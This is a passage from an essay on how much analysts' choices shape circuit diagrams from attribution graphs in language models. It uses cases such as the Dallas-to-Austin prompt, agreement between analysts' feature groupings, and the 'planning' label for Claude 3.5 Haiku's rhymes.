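| Dictionary | Cross-layer or single-layer transcoder | Path lengths, completeness and replacement scores |
| Target token | "DAG" alone, or up to ten likely tokens | No comparison in Anthropic's two papers |
| Pruning threshold | Nodes with 80 per cent of the influence | Node counts and scores |
| Nodes kept for the diagram | 21 features for Dallas | Scores for some public subgraphs, but not for Anthropic's diagrams |
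| Labels | "Texas" | Accuracy on text and success in swaps, for some labels |
| Groups | "Michael Jordan" | How recognisable some groups are, but not those in Anthropic's diagrams |
| "Boring" nodes left out | Features for "this is a math problem" | No figure, because Anthropic's researchers chose not to measure it |

Most of these measurements describe a graph or a single label. They don't test whether a different choice by the analyst would have led to a different diagram.

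### Choosing what to trace

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. They present their published examples as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but do not guarantee it, and they call their selection "undoubtedly a biased sample".

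Anyone who judged Haiku by the successful graphs alone would probably overestimate how much of its behaviour runs through legible features, because the method fails on some kinds of prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a short text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain the main step, which is how attention selected that word. Another prompt asks for malware in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

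Analysts also choose the prompt's wording and the model. The addition prompts begin with "calc:" because Anthropic's 18-layer research model does much better with that prefix. Ameisen and colleagues used the 18-layer model for their other examples but switched to Haiku for addition, where its patterns were clearer. The smaller 18-layer model has similar families of features, but they are less precise, and it gets 98.6 per cent of the sums right, compared with 100 per cent for Haiku. The researchers published both graphs, but the main diagram shows the tidier one.

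The analyst's choice of target token determines what the graph explains. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues point out that a graph explains why a model behaved one way but not why it didn't behave another way. This matters when the explanation depends on inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits the suppressed features because they are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. An analyst can add inactive features to a graph, but must first suspect that they matter.

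Even the calculation of influence involves a choice. Ameisen and colleagues mention two ways to handle negative edges, dropping the minus sign or setting the edge to zero. Suppose a node has inputs of +6, +2 and −2. Dropping the sign gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the suppressing node is as likely to survive pruning as the weaker promoting one. Setting negative edges to zero gives shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so this edge adds nothing to the suppressing node's influence. An analyst who starts from a graph pruned the second way might never learn that anything opposed the answer.

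### What a diagram leaves out and what it adds

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three questions about a circuit: whether people can interpret its parts, whether the parts suffice to explain the behaviour, and whether the model uses them. They measured how much of the model's behaviour the graphs capture and ran interventions to test whether the model uses the mechanisms. But they did not score the coherence of their supernodes or the sufficiency of their finished diagrams. They describe the published accounts as simplified stories of an already limited understanding. Lindsey and colleagues likewise call what they present "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

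A diagram might score low mostly because it leaves out "boring" features. But without a score, it is hard to tell whether a diagram leaves out only those features or half of the mechanism.

Some omissions are easy to find because the researchers mention them. In the multiple-choice example about the Second World War, they simplified the diagram by leaving out a direct path from the token "B" and another path through a "say B" feature. In the diagrams for the opposite of "small", they left out a group labeled "predict size" because its effect was weaker than the others'.

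Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more principled way to identify boring features, by tracing a family of related prompts and ignoring any feature that is active on all of them. For a family of sums, this would remove "this is a math problem". But for questions about state capitals, it would also remove the "say a capital" features, which supply half of the explanation for "Austin". If the analyst added questions about each state's largest city, those features would be kept because they would no longer be active on every prompt. The analyst would therefore still decide what counts as background by choosing the prompts.

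A diagram can also contain steps that the researchers added and the graph does not show. In the antonym diagrams, one of the main steps is a dotted line connecting the "antonym" features to the "say large" features. The antonym features seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the method cannot trace. Lindsey and colleagues call this interaction crucial and treat it as something of a counterexample to their own approach. The dotted line is still a reasonable inference, because replacing the antonym features with synonym features made Haiku produce a synonym in English, French and Chinese.

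### Five readings of the Dallas prompt

Several groups have studied the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, with small differences in wording, so their readings can be roughly compared.

| Model | Reader | Units grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic's researchers | Transcoder features | Include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin" |
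| Gemma-2-2B | Public human annotation | 21 transcoder features | Five, including groups for Dallas, Texas and capital cities |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe prompting | 458 transcoder features | "Dallas", "Texas", "Austin", "capital", "state", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)", "Say (Austin)" |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Human selection | Neurons | "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "state", "location", "say Austin", "say a capital", "say a location" |
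| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | ADAG | Neurons | 64 for a whole set of capitals questions, including "Dallas Texas" and "capital city first token" |

Every reading includes Texas and features for capitals. Arora and colleagues describe the circuits found in Anthropic's models and in Llama as very similar, with the model recalling the state and then its capital. The models come from three companies, and the units include both transcoder features and ordinary neurons, so it would be surprising if an accident of one dictionary or the habits of one research team had produced the Texas step every time.

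However, the readings are not fully independent. The question suggests Texas to anyone who knows where Dallas is, and the later readers knew the published result for Haiku. In probe prompting, the expectation is part of the procedure. According to Birardi and Paulo, the instructions for writing the probes list the concepts they expect to find in the graph. The program names a feature after a word in the probes, so no supernode could have been called "Texas" if the probes had never mentioned Texas. The expectation explains why the name was available, but not why particular features respond to the word or why amplifying such features can redirect the model's answer.

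The readings differ in many other ways, and most of these differences could come from the model or the units. For example, Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of only 0.30, while Llama gives it 0.965. Gemma may therefore have more activity related to other answers, which could be why its graph has a "Say (Texas)" group and Anthropic's diagram for Haiku does not. We can't attribute that difference to the analysts unless they read the same graph.

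The two Llama readings are more useful here because they concern the same model and the same type of unit. The people who selected the supernodes kept "Dallas" and "Texas" apart, while ADAG combined them, which left no step from city to state in its diagram. ADAG clustered neurons over many questions, so the two readings did not start from identical evidence. But because the model was the same, the difference between the diagrams must come from how the people and ADAG prepared and read the evidence.

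The two Gemma readings have the same main line, from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but account for different amounts of the computation. The human annotation has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Probe prompting grouped about 22 times as many features and raised the scores to 0.83 and 0.53. The human annotation's smaller diagram is much easier to follow, but its boxes don't show that most of the influence from prompt to answer passes at some point through something outside them.

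These scores are comparable only if the two subgraphs come from similar graphs. On the prompt about patent examiners, changing the type of transcoder shifted the replacement score by about as much as these two readings differ, before any analyst had chosen a node.

### Would two analysts draw the same diagram?

To find out how much a claimed circuit depends on the individual analyst, researchers would have to give several people the same graph and compare their readings. The evaluations of automatic grouping and description compare a program with a single human reading of each graph, so they can't show whether a second person would have disagreed with that reading as much as the program did.

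Statisticians have standard ways to measure agreement between groupings. Suppose two analysts group six features as follows.

- Analyst 1: {a, b, c}, {d, e}, {f}
- Analyst 2: {a, b}, {c, d, e}, {f}

Six features form 15 pairs. Both analysts group a with b and d with e, and both keep the same nine pairs apart. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which they agree, which is 11 ÷ 15, or 0.73.

This figure is flattering because most pairs would be apart in almost any grouping of this kind. The adjusted Rand index corrects for agreement expected by chance. Each analyst puts four pairs together, so with groups of these sizes filled at random, they would be expected to share 4 × 4 ÷ 15, or about 1.07 pairs. They actually share 2, and the most they could share is 4. The adjusted index is therefore

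(2 − 1.07) ÷ (4 − 1.07) ≈ 0.32,

on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two analysts differ only over feature c, but in such a small graph that is a large difference.

Even the adjusted index has a drawback for circuits. Suppose one analyst sorts twelve features into "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", with four in each. The table compares this grouping with two others.

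| Second analyst's grouping | Adjusted Rand index | Resulting story |
|---|---|---|
| Moves one feature from "Dallas" to "Texas" and one from "Texas" to "say Austin" | 0.51 | City, then state, then capital |
| Merges "Dallas" and "Texas" | 0.52 | No step from city to state |

The index is nearly the same in both rows, although the first analyst would accept the story in the top row and reject the one in the bottom row. A study of agreement between analysts would therefore need to measure more than how they group features.

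A study of how much analysts agree could begin by comparing the nodes each one keeps. If one keeps 21 nodes and another keeps 30, with 15 in common, they share 15 of the 36 nodes that either chose, or 42 per cent. The study could then use the Rand index to compare how they grouped the 15 shared nodes. It could also compare the arrows they drew and, perhaps most usefully, their predictions about an intervention. If two analysts choose different nodes but both predict that replacing the Texas features with California features will produce "Sacramento", they agree about the mechanism in a way that matters. They lack that agreement if they predict different answers, even when their groups are identical.

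### When several circuits fit one behaviour

Disagreement doesn't always mean that one analyst is wrong. A circuit is non-identifiable when the available evidence fits several different accounts equally well.

Suppose a model answers "Austin" whenever that answer receives at least 5 units of input. A route through Texas features supplies 6 units, and a direct route from Dallas supplies another 6. If a circuit is the smallest set of parts that still gives the right answer, either route qualifies on its own. An analyst can't choose between them by running more tests of whether each route gives the right answer.

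Suppression experiments can make the problem worse. Switching off the Texas route leaves 6 units, so the answer survives and the route seems unimportant. Reversing the route with a multiplier of −1, as researchers often do, gives −6 + 6 = 0, and the answer disappears. The same happens with the direct route. An analyst who reversed only one route could therefore conclude that it was the circuit, whichever route they chose.

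An attribution graph records the contributions of both two-step reasoning and a shortcut, so Lindsey and colleagues could report that the two operate side by side in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues warn against looking only for necessary parts, since several mechanisms often contribute in parallel and none may be necessary. But the analyst still has to decide whether to include both routes in the diagram.

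The choice of units can also lead to different accounts of the same behavior. Hanna and colleagues described a mechanism for how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, later studied the same task using cross-layer transcoders and found a collection of rough rules, as Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint review. One feature is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers and suppresses smaller ones. Other features promote large numbers whatever the starting year is. Another promotes even numbers after an odd starting year, which seems to be no use for this task.

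Goodfire's researchers say their account differs somewhat from the earlier one, mainly because some features respond to such narrow ranges of years. They think the narrow ranges probably result from how training rewards sparse transcoders, and that graphs for many starting years might reveal a more general mechanism. If so, the two accounts could describe the same computation at different levels of detail, one as a list of cases and the other as a general rule. The disagreement over addition, where transcoders show a lookup table and other methods show a helix, might have a similar explanation.

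Accounts at different levels of detail can still conflict when they lead to different predictions. If the feature for even numbers matters in GPT-2, suppressing it after an odd starting year should make odd answers relatively more likely. An account that treats the mechanism as a plain comparison of two numbers gives no reason to expect this.

### "Planning" as a test of a loaded label

An analyst claims much more with some labels than with others. "Texas" names what a group of features responds to, while "planning" describes what a model does, and most readers already associate that word with foresight and intention.

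Lindsey and colleagues used the label for the couplet about a man who grabs a carrot because his hunger is "like a starving rabbit". They had expected improvisation, in which features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combine only when Haiku reaches the last word. When they traced back from "rabbit", they found important parts of the circuit on the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" lead to features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the line.

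A label like this is easier to assess if its implications are separated, as in the table.

| Implication of "planning" | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the last word before it writes the line | Looked for features for the word | Found them in about half of the poems they investigated |
| The early features affect the last word | Suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one position at a time | The last word changed only when they intervened on the line break |
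| The early features affect the words in between | Suppressed "rabbit" and let Haiku choose the middle of the line | The wording changed to lead towards "habit" |
| The effect occurs in other poems | Added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 poems | Haiku ended the line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases |

This is much stronger support than most labels have. The experiment on the middle of the line is particularly useful because a feature could influence the last word without affecting the words that lead up to it. The graph for the word "like" suggests that the "rabbit" features affect the middle of the line by promoting features that are active before phrases such as "like a".

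The published examples also show the limits of the evidence. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". Either the researchers counted near matches or they included an example that doesn't fit. Either way, the feature seems to promote the idea of a rabbit as well as the word. In another example, the first line ends in "light" and the altered second line ends in "green", so the added feature was strong enough to override the rhyme. This shows that such a feature can control the last word, but not that Haiku normally balances it against the poem's other constraints.

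The figure of about half also affects how general the claim can be. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may lack features for the chosen words in the poems without planning features, or that Haiku may not always plan. Under the first explanation, planning could still be Haiku's usual method, but under the second, "Haiku plans its rhymes" is true only some of the time.

A more cautious label would be "candidate rhyme, active on the line break". It fits everything in the table and doesn't imply intention. Whether "planning" is also correct depends on what counts as planning, which neither the graph nor the experiments can settle.

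One solution is to define a label such as "planning" before looking at the results. Hanna and Ameisen did this in a 2026 study that used cross-layer transcoders. According to Birardi and Paulo's summary, the study set two falsifiable conditions for planning: the features must predict a word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect that word. The study reports planning in this sense in language models. On the rabbit couplet, Haiku's features appear to meet both conditions. Someone who thinks planning requires more, such as comparing several options and rejecting the worse ones, can accept these results and still object to the label, but the disagreement would then be about an explicit definition.

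### How much of the story is in the graph?

The best evidence that a claimed circuit comes mostly from the graph rather than the analyst is in cases where the analysts expected something else. The team that studied rhymes expected the model to improvise, but found activity on the line break, before the next line began. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. An analyst who read familiar ideas into the features would probably have found carrying, but the team found two parallel routes in the graph, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its last digit.

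Replication also supports this view. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that several teams wrote their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings on other models. In Birardi and Paulo's Dallas experiment, the feature groups chosen by a human redirected Gemma's answer for 38 of 49 states, while the random control did so for none. If the annotator's choice of features had hardly mattered, the control should have done about as well.

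However, the published accounts come from a minority of prompts, and each one leaves out most of its graph. Analysts are also most likely to get results like the Texas step right, because they know the answer before they start. Experienced researchers had less to guide them when they read the passages for the "_6 + _9" feature, and they settled on a plausible label that was wrong. The replications have a similar weakness, since people who know what an earlier study found may stop looking once they find it too.

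The analyst contributes more to some parts of a diagram than to others. There is good evidence that Haiku, Gemma and Llama have features or neurons related to Texas, and that changing them can change the answer in the expected way. An analyst could not have created those results by choosing a name. The evidence is much weaker for the boundaries between the boxes, the decision to draw only a few arrows, and the impression that the boxes show most of the model's computation. Those parts depend heavily on the analyst's choices, and verbs such as "plans" depend partly on how the analyst defines them.

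A control experiment could measure the analyst's contribution more directly. Researchers could give analysts a mix of real graphs and graphs whose edges a program had shuffled, with the features and labels unchanged, without telling them which were which. If the analysts produced equally convincing explanations for both, those explanations would come mainly from the labels and what the analysts already knew about the prompt. If the analysts could not make sense of the shuffled graphs, their explanations of the real ones would depend heavily on the edges.
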